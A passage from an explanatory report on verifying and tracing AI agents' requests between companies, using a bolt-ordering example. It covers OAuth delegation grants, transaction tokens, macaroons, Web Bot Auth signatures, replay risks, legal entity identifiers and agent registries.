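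Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, fill in the details for one common case, in which Birch already lets Alder's staff log in with their Alder accounts. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is the format of the token shown earlier.) The agent sends Alder's identity provider, the system that handles staff logins, proof that Mara has logged in. It receives a grant with these claims, among others:

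| Information | Claim | Required? | What Birch's server does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's identity provider | `iss` | Yes | Checks that it trusts this issuer |
| Mara | `sub` | Yes | Matches her to a local account, sometimes with the help of other claims |
| The client | `client_id` | Yes | Rejects the grant unless this client presents it |
| Permissions | `scope` or `authorization_details` | Only if Alder grants specific ones | May allow fewer |
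| The acting agent | `act` | No | The draft sets no rules |

Alder vouches for all of this. Birch can check the client for itself, because the client also has to log in to Birch's server with credentials registered there.

Parecki and colleagues let the client send an actor token, but leave later documents to define how a server should check it and whether the grant should then contain `act`. They warn that a client could combine Mara's valid token with one from an unrelated program and obtain a grant that overstates that program's authority. They also point out that the client's identity cannot replace the actor's. Even if two companies follow the draft exactly, Birch may therefore learn only about Mara and a registered client.

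The grant also shows only that Alder's policy allowed the client to act for Mara, not that she asked for bolts. Alder's administrators set a policy on which clients may act for which people, and the identity provider applies it. Birch doesn't ask Mara to approve anything. The provider may also accept a refresh token in place of a recent login, so an agent could obtain a grant in Mara's name while she is asleep. Alder can include the time and method of her login in the grant, but it doesn't have to.

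If Birch uses an agent to order steel from a mill, that agent can't reuse Alder's grant. It needs a new grant from an identity provider that the mill trusts, or some other arrangement. If the mill needs Mara's name, Alder depends on Birch to pass it on.

### Inside Birch

Once Birch accepts the order, its stock, credit and shipping services may all handle it. If they pass the agent's access token among themselves, a thief has more places to find it. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a replacement for use within one trust domain. When the order arrives, a token service inside Birch issues a short-lived, signed transaction token, and the internal services use that instead. *Transaction Tokens* requires each trust domain to have exactly one logical token service.

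The transaction token holds fixed information about who started the transaction and what they asked for, such as 5,000 bolts for $2,000. Kasselman and colleagues write that each token also has a unique transaction identifier and can't serve as an access token or authorize the same transaction with a different amount. Investigators could use the identifier to match entries in several of Birch's logs. The token protects the order only after it reaches Birch, so if the agent asked for 50,000 bolts instead of 5,000, the token would contain 50,000.

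Several proposals would carry this information beyond one company. *Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile for OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (Fletcher et al., 2026) would let a workload exchange its transaction token for a cross-domain grant. *Cross-domain Transaction Tokens* (2026), another draft, is meant to keep users, workloads and permissions auditable throughout a chain of calls between companies.

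Another IETF draft adapts transaction tokens to groups of agents. Each time one agent hands over to another, the token service would issue a new token with updated information about the agents but keep the original `sub` and `act`. In RFC 8693, however, the outer `act` always identifies the current actor. An investigator who found the purchasing agent in `act` would therefore have to know which convention applied before concluding that this agent placed the order.

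### Which chains can an outsider check?

Suppose an auditor who works for neither company wants to check every handover between Mara and the order. With a nested `act` claim, the auditor can verify the issuer's signature, but this shows only what the issuer recorded. If Alder's authorization server was misconfigured or controlled by an attacker, the chain could contain a handover that never happened, and the signature would still be valid.

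Another family of tokens lets each holder add restrictions without asking a server. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced one design in *Macaroons* (2014). It relies on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a text into a short tag. Nobody can compute the tag without the key or work back from the tag to the key. Birch would create a macaroon for Alder's account by applying its secret key *k* to an identifier:

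*t*₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier)

Before passing the macaroon on, the purchasing agent could add the restriction "at most 5,000 bolts", using the old tag as the key for a new one:

*t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, "at most 5,000 bolts")

It gives the ordering agent the identifier, the restriction and *t*₁, but not *t*₀. The ordering agent can add further restrictions in the same way, but it can't remove the first one without *t*₀. Birch recomputes the tags, starting from *k*, and compares the last one with the tag it received.

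The auditor can't repeat this check without *k*, and anyone who has *k* can also forge macaroons. The tags also don't show who added a restriction. A macaroon gives Birch good evidence of the limits on an order, but it gives an outsider almost no evidence about the people and programs behind the order.

Biscuit, an open-source token format, replaces the shared secret with key pairs. The issuer signs the first block of the token, which includes a new public key. The matching private key travels with the token, so the holder can sign another block that narrows the permissions and includes the next public key. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check all the blocks in order. These keys are temporary and belong to no named party, so the auditor can verify that some holder limited the order to 5,000 bolts, but not that the purchasing agent did so. Biscuit also supports blocks that an outside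 party signs with its own long-term key. If the companies agreed to use such blocks, they could identify the signers by name.

Both designs save time because an agent can restrict a token for a sub-agent without contacting a server. The issuer therefore has no record of the handover unless the agents report it.

*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has both the agent and the authorization server sign the record of a handover. When the purchasing agent hands over to the ordering agent, it signs a record that identifies both agents and the server and includes the time, the permissions and a reference to Mara's original consent. The server checks that the new permissions don't exceed the old ones, adds its own signature and puts the record in the ordering agent's token. A separate part of the token can hold server-signed evidence of Mara's consent, with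 the text she saw and how and when she confirmed it.

Only this design aims to let an outside auditor verify a named and dated record of each handover between agents. The auditor needs authentic public keys for every delegating agent and every authorization server involved, possibly long after those keys have gone out of use. An attacker who controls the purchasing agent can still sign a handover in its name, and the ordering agent signs nothing to show that it accepted the task.

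Some of the draft's other advice makes the check harder. A full chain reveals which agents Alder uses and how it organizes them, so Liu and colleagues suggest that a summary may be enough for the final recipient, but an auditor can't verify each handover from a summary. They also prefer a code for the operation to a description that might contain personal data. The code helps the auditor only if someone has kept the text that Mara saw. If a complete token is too large for a web request, the server can keep the details and put a reference in the token. The auditor would then depend on the server's records.

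### How far the drafts have got

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it. A working group may adopt a draft and later send it for approval. The IETF has approved Token Exchange and identity chaining, but both let companies leave the agent's name out of the token. According to the IETF's approval notice, identity chaining has many implementations, including one in version 26.5 of Keycloak, an open-source identity server.

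Liu and colleagues present their framework as a combination of existing specifications, but four of its six parts are drafts developed alongside it, including the one that defines the signed chain.

| Proposal | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|
| Token Exchange, Jones and colleagues | Published standard |
| Identity chaining, Schwenkschuster and colleagues | Approved; still waiting for an editor on 21 August 2026, and not yet published |
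| Identity Assertion grant, Parecki and colleagues | Working group draft; version 04, dated 21 May 2026, had an expiry date of 22 November |
| Transaction tokens, Tulshibagwale and colleagues | Working group draft; the IETF group's final call for comments on version 08 ended on 10 April 2026, and version 11 followed on 30 July |
| Transaction tokens traded for grants, Fletcher and colleagues | Individual draft; version 02, dated 6 July 2026 |
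| Agent named at consent, Senarath | Individual draft; version 00 expired on 3 November 2025 |
| Common rules for actors, McGuinness | Individual draft; version 00 had an expiry date of 1 November 2026 |
| Signed delegation chain, Liu and colleagues | Individual draft; version 00 expires on 7 January 2027 |
| Linked identity and delegation tokens, South and colleagues | Research paper, not an IETF draft |

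## What does a signed web request prove?

Workload certificates and OAuth tokens work only if Birch has already registered the agent or agreed to trust Alder's issuer. An agent that compares bolt prices on a hundred suppliers' websites has no such arrangement with most of them. Web Bot Auth, a protocol Meunier and Major are drafting at the IETF, lets a website recognize an agent without one. The agent signs each request and includes a web address where the website can fetch the agent's public key.

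The signing method comes from RFC 9421, *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024). This general standard defines how to sign chosen parts of a message in HTTP, the protocol for web requests. Machines between the sender and the receiver often alter a request, for example by adding a header, so a signature over the whole request could fail for harmless reasons. The sender therefore lists the parts its signature covers, and the receiver checks only those.

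### One order, signed

Suppose Alder's agent finds the cheapest bolts in Birch's public web shop, where Alder has no account. At 09:00 UTC on 5 December 2026 it sends this request (with the key fingerprint and signature shortened):

```
POST /orders?delivery=standard HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.birch.example
Content-Type: application/json
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agents.alder.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1")
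  ;created=1796461200;expires=1796547600
  ;keyid="q3Zr...8sU";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:hT9k...Qw==:

{"item": "M8 steel bolt", "quantity": 5000}
```

`Signature-Agent` contains the address where Alder publishes its keys. `Signature-Input` lists the covered parts and some details about the signature, and `Signature` contains the signature itself. The label `sig1` links the three headers.

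The agent doesn't send the text that it signs. Its software assembles that text from the request, and Birch's software later does the same with the request it receives. For this order, the text is:

```
"@authority": shop.birch.example
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://agents.alder.example"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1")
  ;created=1796461200;expires=1796547600
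  ;keyid="q3Zr...8sU";tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The first entry is the host name of Birch's shop, and the second is Alder's address. The third, which is a single line in practice, repeats the list of covered parts, with the signature's start and expiry times, a fingerprint of the public key and a tag that marks the protocol. Under the September 2026 draft by Meunier and Major, a signature must cover at least this much.

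The signature does not cover the method (`POST`), the path (`/orders`), the delivery option, the content type or the order itself. If a faulty program between the sender and the receiver changed 5,000 bolts to 50,000, the signature check would still succeed.

If Alder also wants to protect the quantity, its agent has to compute a hash of the order, send it in a `Content-Digest` header and include that header in the signed text. Meunier and Major don't require this. Most automated traffic consists of requests to read a page, and an agent sending a large body would first have to hold all of it in memory to compute the hash.

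### How Birch checks the signature

1. Birch's server reads the address in `Signature-Agent`. The sender chose this address, so it is only a claim, and Birch must not yet base any decision on it.
2. Unless it has a recent copy, the server fetches Alder's key directory, a file of public keys at `https://agents.alder.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. It must not follow a redirect to another address.
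3. It picks the key whose fingerprint matches `keyid`.
4. It assembles the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature with that key.
5. It checks that the signature has not expired and that it covers the `Signature-Agent` address.
6. It logs the address it fetched and the key, and stores the directory so that it can check later requests without fetching it again.

Birch can then limit, allow or block that address, much as websites now do with IP addresses. The address stays the same when Alder changes its keys, so Birch still recognizes the agent.

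The check can also end without a result if Alder's directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise websites to record such a request as "unverified", separately from one with an invalid signature, because an outage is not evidence about the sender. If the directory loads but no longer lists the key, Birch must stop accepting the key for that address. Alder would also withdraw a stolen key by removing it from the directory, but Birch might keep accepting the key until its stored copy expires.

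Birch must look up each key by address and fingerprint together. Suppose Birch has stored the keys of Cedar, the procurement firm. A program at Cedar then signs a request with Cedar's key but gives Alder's address. If Birch searches by fingerprint alone, it finds Cedar's key, the check succeeds, and Birch logs the request as Alder's. Birch never contacts Alder's directory, so Alder can't detect the false entry or stop it.

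Jonathan Hoyland raised a related risk at a Montreal meeting in November 2025, according to the IETF's minutes (2025). Anyone can list someone else's public key at their own address. Cedar could copy Alder's public key into its own directory. It couldn't sign anything with that key, and it couldn't claim the bolt order, because the signed text contains Alder's address. But someone who read Cedar's directory might wrongly conclude that Cedar held the private key. Meunier and Major now recommend that the server sign its directory with every key listed there, which Cedar couldn't do with Alder's key.

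An agent may point to the standard directory or to a key file at any other web address. HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, confirms which host served the file but not who controls its path, and some sites let each customer publish at their own path. The standard directory's path is reserved for the domain operator, so only a key listed there can be attributed to that operator.

### What a valid signature establishes

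If every step succeeds, Birch knows that someone who holds the private key for a public key published at `agents.alder.example` signed the covered parts of the request. According to Meunier and Major, this shows nothing about who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorized the request.

A fraudster could register `alder-purchasing.example`, publish a key there and pass every check. Linking either address to a legally registered company takes other evidence. The fraudster could also abandon the address after a bad order and set up another. Meunier and Major accept this, since they designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognize them from one visit to the next. A signature lets Birch build up a history with Alder's address, and a stranger who copies the agent's user-agent string can't use that history.

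Birch also can't forge Alder's signature. RFC 9421 allows HMAC tags, but Web Bot Auth forbids them because, as with macaroons, anyone who can check a tag can also forge one.

If all twenty copies of the agent use one key, the signature doesn't distinguish the fourteenth from the others. Meunier and Major recommend a separate key for each automated client, partly to help attribution, and separate directories for agents that an operator wants websites to tell apart. They also warn against long-lived identifiers that would let websites track activity, and against keys tied to a person, so Mara doesn't appear in the signed order.

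This is awkward for a site when thousands of people use one agent. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes how an intermediary hides its users from servers. Cloudflare, which runs proxies for websites and employs Meunier, has an interest in the solution. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports that a site can now use a "Hashed User ID" to act on one account behind a shared agent. Birch could then block one abusive customer of a shopping assistant without blocking the rest, but it still wouldn't know who the customer was.

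To prove any of this later, Birch must keep the covered parts exactly as they arrived, along with the three headers and the public key, which Alder may later remove from its directory. RFC 9421 defines no format for storing them together. Anders Rundgren, a developer, pointed this out on the IETF's HTTP mailing list in October 2025 and said he was working on signature formats better suited to archiving. In the same exchange, Obenour (2025), in *Binding HTTP signatures (RFC 9421) to TLS*, objected that signing text assembled from a message gives programmers far more room for exploitable mistakes, and cited past flaws of this kind in signatures on XML documents. Richer, who co-edited the standard, replied that its authors had deliberately kept the signature separate from the message and had tried to make the tradeoffs clear.

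### Replaying a signature

Alder's signature on the bolt order is valid for 24 hours, the longest period Meunier and Major recommend. Encryption hides the headers from outsiders on the network, but suppose Birch's server writes them to a debugging log. At 23:00, someone with access to the log copies the three signature headers and attaches them to a new request for 50,000 bolts with a different delivery address.

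Birch's server assembles the signed text again. The host, Alder's address, the times and the key are the same, so the text is identical and the old signature matches it. Birch records a second verified request from `agents.alder.example`, while Alder's log contains only the morning's order for 5,000.

The copied signature would work equally well with any other method, path or body sent to `shop.birch.example` until 09:00 the next day. It would fail at another supplier's shop, because it covers Birch's host name. Covering more of the request narrows what the thief can do:

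| What the signature covers | What the thief can still send before it expires |
|---|---|
| Host | Any request to Birch's shop |
| Host, method and path | An order for any quantity, with any delivery option |
| Host, method, path and content digest | The same 5,000 bolts again, with any delivery option |
| Method, full address and content digest | An exact repeat of the order |
| All of these and a nonce that Birch remembers | Nothing, if Birch's servers share one record of nonces |

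A nonce is a single-use value, like the unique ID in a WIMSE proof token, and is optional in Web Bot Auth. All of Birch's servers must check and update the same record of nonces in a single step, or two of them could accept the same order at the same moment. A signature that covers the full address breaks if a machine along the way reorders the options after the question mark.

Birch can require more than the minimum. It can refuse a request and send back a list of the parts it wants signed, and a cooperating agent then signs again. A cautious shop might accept a signature over the host name when an agent reads a price list, but require a content digest and a nonce when the agent places an order.

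Operators have some reason to reuse one signature for many requests over the same connection, because HTTP's compression can replace the repeated headers with a short reference, whereas a new signature must be sent in full. Meunier and Major advise against this because anyone who sees the signature can use it as a bearer credential. They allow a busy site to check one signature and then issue a session credential for later requests, but a thief can steal that too. They therefore warn that the session should not last longer than the signature or permit more than the signature covered.

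If Birch logged the full headers, it may find the same signature value on both orders after a replay. This would suggest theft but not prove it, since Alder's agent might have reused the signature itself. A signature that covers only the host name shows that Alder's key signed some request to Birch that day, but not whether Alder sent the order for 50,000.

### Stricter uses of the same standard

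WIMSE's signed requests follow a stricter profile of RFC 9421. The IETF (2026) announced version 03 of that profile between April and June. The profile also requires the agent to sign the method, the target and the content, so Birch would reject both the altered order and the 50,000-bolt replay.

With WIMSE, Birch learns the workload's name but must already trust Alder's issuer. With Web Bot Auth, Birch needs no such preparation but learns only an address. If Alder buys from Birch every week, the WIMSE profile gives both companies much better evidence about each order. The profile is of little use to an agent that visits a supplier once.

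Signatures in commerce protocols also tend to cover more of the request. UCP, the Universal Commerce Protocol for shopping agents, uses RFC 9421 signatures with a digest of the body and is meant to stop anyone from replaying a signed message with a different HTTP method or path.

None of these signatures shows that the agent has permission to buy. *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Bormann, Richer and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying an OAuth access token to the key that signs the request. Birch could then check in one request that the agent had a permission and held the right key. The proposal is an individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF.

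### Two signatures on one request

An agent may reach Birch through another company's software. Suppose Alder's agent controls a web browser that another company, Elm, runs on its own machines. The agent signs the request under the label `agent`, and Elm's browser adds a second signature under the label `browser`. Each signature has its own `Signature-Agent` address, and Birch checks each signature with a key from its address.

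Elm's signature can also cover the agent's, which preserves evidence that the agent contributed to the request. To do this, Elm must sign four things:

- the agent's signature
- the agent's `Signature-Input` entry
- the agent's `Signature-Agent` address
- every other part of the request that the agent signed, such as the method and path

The last requirement prevents someone from moving Elm's signature to a request for a different page. The `Signature-Input` entry might contain the word `@path` but not the path itself. If Elm signed only that entry and the agent's signature value, Elm's signature would still be valid after someone moved all the headers to the other request.

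If Elm changed something that the agent had signed, such as the path, Elm's signature must not cover the agent's signature. Elm can still sign the altered request in its own name. Birch will then probably find that Elm's signature is valid and the agent's is not, and it should not treat the valid signature as making the agent's valid.

When both signatures are valid and Elm's covers the agent's, Birch has evidence that Elm's browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature on it. Meunier and Major caution that this doesn't show that Alder authorized Elm to act for it. They leave delegation to other documents, so Birch would need a token or a contract to establish that authorization.

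### When a proxy does the checking

Many websites use a proxy run by another company. Like a WIMSE proof token, a signed request can pass through the proxy intact, so Birch's own server can check the signature as long as the proxy keeps the headers and doesn't change anything the signature covers. If the proxy replaced `shop.birch.example` with the name of an internal server, the signature would no longer match the request.

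The proxy can instead check the signature itself and pass the result to Birch's server. This saves Birch work, and a proxy that serves many sites can fetch Alder's keys once for all of them. Birch's server then receives only the proxy's report that the request had a valid signature from Alder's address. Birch relies on the proxy to match the address with the right key, apply the expiry time and use a recent directory. The server also needs a protected channel to the proxy, because otherwise anyone who could reach the server directly could send it a false report.

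Meunier and Major treat the proxy's report as a matter of local policy, not a replacement for the original signature. They advise proxies not to strip the signature headers. If a proxy strips them anyway, an investigator who has only Birch's log can't repeat the check and has to ask the proxy company for its records. Even with the headers, the investigator needs to know which parts of the request the signature covered, since "verified" in a log could refer to the host name alone or to the whole order.

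### Where the working group stands

The IETF approved the charter of the Web Bot Auth working group on 23 October 2025. The group planned to submit its main specifications for approval in April 2026 and a document of operational advice in August. In early September 2026, the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page still listed those milestones with no documents attached.

The draft by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google became a working group document on 1 September 2026. Version 00 expires on 5 March 2027. The group could still change which parts of a request the signature covers and what the address means.

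The charter limits the work to websites that mainly serve people. This includes Birch's web shop but not its ordering API or interfaces between agents. The charter also excludes authenticating the person an agent works for.

Some participants doubted the approach from the start. At the Montreal meeting, Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell asked the group to define the problem and its use cases first. Campbell also suggested that mutual TLS would be better and cheaper. Mutual TLS would make it harder to replay a copied header, but a server behind a proxy would still have to trust what the proxy reports about the client.

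Rescorla has since proposed an alternative. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a system that lets a website separate wanted from unwanted bots and limit their traffic without tying a request to a specific sender. The agenda for the group's July meeting gave each proposal 40 minutes (IETF, 2026). A site that only wants to control its traffic may prefer the anonymous system because it reveals less about visitors, but that system would not help Birch find out who ordered 50,000 bolts.

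## How does a verified key lead to a responsible person or company?

Suppose Birch receives an order for 50,000 bolts with a signature that covers the quantity, and finds the matching key at `agents.alder.example`. Birch ships the bolts, but nobody pays. It can't send a bill to a key, so it has to find the company behind the web address and someone there who can answer for the order. That takes several steps, and different parties check them:

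| Step | Who checks it, and how | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Key to web address | Birch fetches the key directory from the address | A thief is using the key, or the directory no longer lists it |
| Web address to domain | Birch relies on the site's HTTPS certificate, whose issuer checked that the applicant controlled the host name | An intruder controls the site, or a customer of the domain's owner controls that address |
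| Domain to registrant | The registrar that sold the domain, often by testing an email address or phone number | The registrant gave a false name, or the public record hides it |
| Registrant to legal entity | Often nobody | An employee or web designer registered the domain, or the company has closed |
| Legal entity to person | The company, from its own records; a public register may list directors | The listed director is a stand-in, or nobody recorded who approved the agent |

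Web Bot Auth links a key to a domain, but not to a person or company. Meunier and Major list eight uses for the protocol, such as limiting an agent's traffic. Six need only the web address, two need the domain, and none needs a company's name. Birch does need a company's name, because it sold goods on credit.

Registrars sell domains cheaply and within minutes, so they tend to check little. A working email address shows only that someone reads mail sent to it. If the public record hides the registrant, Birch may need a court order to get the name, which could be that of a web designer who set up Alder's site years ago. Most proposals for tracing a key more reliably to a responsible party therefore don't rely on the registrar.

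### Certificates that name a company

The cheapest HTTPS certificates show only that the applicant controlled the domain. For an organization-validated certificate, the issuer also checks that the organization exists, usually against a government register, and puts its name and location in the certificate. If Alder's key directory has such a certificate, Birch can read the company's name when it fetches the key.

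The main argument for these certificates is that browsers already accept the issuers and auditors already inspect them. However, many operators have little reason to buy one, because Web Bot Auth doesn't require it and free automated services generally issue the cheaper kind.

The name can also be misleading. Companies in different places can have the same name, so a fraudster could register another Alder abroad and get a genuine certificate for it. Birch would have to compare the location as well as the name. The certificate identifies whoever runs the website, and someone else may run the agent. If Cedar operates the agent and Alder publishes Cedar's key, Birch will find Alder's name and have to ask Alder who operates the agent.

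### A number for every company

A legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for one legal entity, which avoids confusion between similar names. Approved issuers compare each company's details with public registers (Manolova, 2026, *Transforming Data into Opportunities*). The LEI record shows which register they used and whether they could confirm all the details, only some, or none because no public source was available.

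The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) runs the system. According to its *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026), companies had more than 3.1 million active LEIs at the end of June, and issuers had fully confirmed the basic details in 87.9% of records. But only 62% of LEIs were in good standing, because many companies skip the yearly renewal, when an issuer rechecks the record. In China, companies had not renewed 97.8% of LEIs. Birch should check when an issuer last verified a record, though a lapsed record isn't a sign of fraud.

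Anyone can copy Alder's LEI into a message, but the verifiable LEI (vLEI) is a signed credential that Alder can prove it holds. IETF's *AGTP-LEI* (2026), a draft on connecting agents to LEIs, describes how GLEIF accredits issuers, which give the credential to companies. Other credentials identify people by their official role or their role in a particular engagement. Birch could use these to identify the manager who approved the agent, as well as the company.

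Kech (2026), in *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*, argues that the law on responsibility is mostly mature but that proof is missing. A hardware key can show that an agent runs on a certain device, but not that the agent represents a licensed importer in Rotterdam. The distinction is sound, though Kech is GLEIF's chief executive and recommends GLEIF's own system.

There is little evidence yet of how well vLEIs work for agents. Kech's *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* (2026) describes one example, a prototype called Agent-Anchor that lets a customer check during a call whether a voice agent belongs to the company it claims to represent. Agent-Anchor was a runner-up in a GLEIF hackathon category in December 2025.

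### Agent cards and registries

An agent can also publish a description of itself. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a standard "card" with fields for the agent's name, purpose, contact addresses and keys. The card is meant to replace the current mixture of user-agent strings, address lists and help pages.

The operator fills in the card, and almost every field is optional. The draft has no field for a company's legal name or registration number. In this design, a registry is a list of web addresses where cards can be found, and anyone can publish a registry. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that malicious actors may list properties that aren't theirs. They require programs that read a registry to check any signatures, but a signature shows only that the keyholder vouches for the card. The contact address may be the most useful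 field for Birch, because if Alder's agent is malfunctioning, an email could resolve the problem in an afternoon.

The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarizes comments on a separate NIST request about agent security. A large group of companies, including Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare, wanted every agent to have its own verifiable credentials, which its owner could cancel at machine speed. GoDaddy, which sells domains, proposed an Agent Name Service based on them. Most companies already have a domain, so this would be easy to adopt, but a domain alone identifies its owner only as well as the registrar has checked.

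The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) records names on a blockchain. *Positioning ENS as a Foundational Layer for AI Agent Identity*, a submission to NIST prepared by ENS supporters, lists three advantages over ordinary domains: people can register names without an intermediary, owners control them with cryptographic keys, and anyone can inspect the history. The history would help Birch see which key controlled a name on the day of the order. But when someone registers a name without an intermediary, there may be nobody to ask for the owner's real name.

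A draft agent registry hosted by the IETF includes a check that an agent's hardware fingerprint is unique, which could make it harder to create thousands of identities on one machine. Because the registry also has a procedure for transferring an identity, Birch would have to find out who held the identity when the order arrived.

### Identifiers that the owner creates

A decentralized identifier (DID) is a name that its owner can create without a central authority. It leads to a document that lists the owner's public keys. Other parties can issue verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about the holder of the DID. For example, a trade body could certify that the holder is a registered manufacturer.

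SpruceID, which builds such software, recommends in its *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) to NIST that each agent have a lasting identity tied to the organization that owns it. Permissions would be separate and short-lived, and a delegation chain would lead back to a responsible legal person. SpruceID argues that OAuth and SPIFFE don't fully support permissions that an agent can carry between organizations and a recipient can verify offline. With this kind of credential, Birch could check Alder's statement without contacting Alder's servers.

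Another comment to NIST, *Re*, comes from developers who use the AT Protocol, which underlies the social network Bluesky. Its primary author, Astral, is an AI agent. The comment reports that more than 40 autonomous agents have lasting DIDs on the network, and describes a way to link them to their operators. The agent publishes a record that identifies its operator, the operator publishes a matching record, and other parties trust the link only if they find both.

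This would stop a stranger's agent from simply naming Alder as its operator. However, the record identifies the operator by another DID, not by a legal name. Either side can also end the link by deleting its record, so Birch would need to save copies when it accepts the order.

A DID lets the party that controls a key prove that control again later, but to learn that party's legal name, Birch needs a credential from an issuer it trusts. SpruceID suggests shared trust registries to help companies decide which issuers to accept. A vLEI could provide the legal name, so Alder might use a DID for its agent and a vLEI for itself.

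*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses to its concept paper. NIST has not chosen among these systems. Its blog post *Back to the Future*, which draws on the comments, recommends tying each agent's identity to the user or system that operates it, but discusses SPIFFE and OAuth rather than LEIs or DIDs.

### An ID for each running agent

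None of these methods necessarily identifies the copy that sent the order. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, such as one user's chat session. The organization running the system would issue the ID, with one part for the system and one for the instance. The ID would link to the system's documentation, a database of incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or were created by it.

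In one example from Chan and colleagues, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent starts sub-agents at several providers. The phone company records each sub-agent's ID with its calls. After victims complain, the police get the providers' logs, perhaps with a warrant, and follow the linked IDs to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might also find the user through IP addresses, so the IDs may only save time. The user could also run the sub-agents privately and send no IDs, unless the phone company refused calls without them.

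Under the 2024 design, a recipient must be able to check that the ID is unaltered, that the claimed issuer created it and that it belongs to this instance. The design does not address whether the issuer is trustworthy or whether the attached information is accurate, which is what Birch most needs to know when looking for a company to bill. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments and warn investigators against relying on an ID alone, because a stolen one could lead them to accuse an innocent user.

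*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) treats the legal link separately and calls it identity binding, which means authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. The paper compares this to a license plate, which connects a car to a driver through a registry. A trusted intermediary could hold Mara's name and release it to Birch only if Birch had a legal claim.

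The paper also shows how a trusted intermediary can fail. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checking. A 2009 study found that the sites TRUSTe certified were significantly less trustworthy than sites without its certificate. An agent registry that earned money from each listing might have the same problem.

Developers have since built parts of these proposals. *AICID* (2026) describes a prototype registry of AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, in which each record should include at least the agent's name, its model version and a linked human operator. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a prototype combining a biometric check of the operator, an identity recorded on a blockchain and a cryptographic proof of which program ran. This could show that a certain person started a certain program, but not that Alder had authorized that person to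 buy bolts. Web Bot Auth is in use on the open web, but it does not cover legal identity.

### When the trail ends at a provider

Suppose instead that Mara uses an assistant from Fir, an invented company that runs agents for two million customers and signs all their requests with one key. Meunier and Major expect the provider to own the signing key. Every check then leads to Fir rather than Mara, even if Fir has an organization-validated certificate and a current LEI.

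Only Fir's records can take the inquiry further. Fir must have logged which account made each request, and Birch must supply enough detail to find the right entry, such as the exact time and the signature value. If Fir signed every request separately and kept the signatures, the signature value should match a single entry. Fir then has to connect the account to a customer. It may have a contract and bank details for a business, but only an email address for someone with a free account.

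Internet providers already handle similar inquiries. An IP address in Birch's log usually identifies only the provider, but in a criminal investigation the provider can look up which subscriber was using the address. Chan and colleagues (2025) offer this as a model for an intermediary that holds identities, but add that it remains to be seen how it would work for agents.

Tracing an IP address can lead to the wrong subscriber if the time is imprecise, because addresses can change and several users may share one. Even a correct match identifies whoever pays for the connection, who may not have been using it. Fir could likewise identify the account holder when someone else had used the account.

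Fir may know more than an internet provider does, because its logs could include the instruction that led to the order. But Fir may delete those logs before Birch can legally compel Fir to hand them over.

People who run their own agents have no such provider. The 2024 paper suggests a service modeled on Let's Encrypt, which issues website certificates automatically. But Let's Encrypt checks who controls a domain, not the owner's name, so a similar service for agents might give Birch an identifier without identifying the person behind it. NIST's post also describes consumer agents as a harder problem than business ones, partly because people share their own logins with agents. The FIDO Alliance, a standards body for logins, is exploring agent credentials tied to users' identities, but the work is at an early stage.

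### Shell companies and abandoned identities

One objection is that only honest people will leave a usable trail. A fraudster can set up a shell company, get a certificate and a legal entity identifier in its name, order 50,000 bolts on credit and disappear. The records may all be accurate, since the company exists and its address matches the register.

Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) records may not show who owns an entity. GLEIF reports that 89% of entities with an LEI declare no direct parent. A parent is a company that includes the entity in its consolidated accounts, so a person who owns a shell company outright doesn't count as one. Issuers had fully confirmed only 51.2% of the direct-parent relationships on record.

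A fraudster could also borrow someone else's identity. Chan and colleagues expect the risk of lasting reputational damage to discourage owners from lending their identities. But an owner could instead make a purchase for the fraudster and hand over the goods, as an adult can buy alcohol for a minor.

A stable identity lets honest parties build a record, and Meunier and Major make this part of their protocol's purpose. If Alder has paid on time for three years under one web address, Birch can give it credit and ask an unknown address to pay in advance. Alder then loses something by abandoning its address, and a fraudster gains little by starting a new one. This works only if Birch treats newcomers worse, which is hard on honest new businesses. A patient fraudster can also pay for small orders for a year, then place a large one and not pay.

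The reply is convincing for accidents, because the operator of a faulty agent usually has no reason to hide and will want to fix the fault. It is much weaker for planned fraud, where the verified identity may give investigators only a few leads, such as the payment for the domain or whoever filed the company's papers. So Birch would be safer asking for payment before it ships.

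## Do agents identify themselves, and should they have to?

Tracing a key to a company helps Birch only if the agent signs its request. Few agents did so at the end of 2025, and no general rule requires them to. Companies that run websites and companies that make agents disagree about whether one should.

### What agents do now

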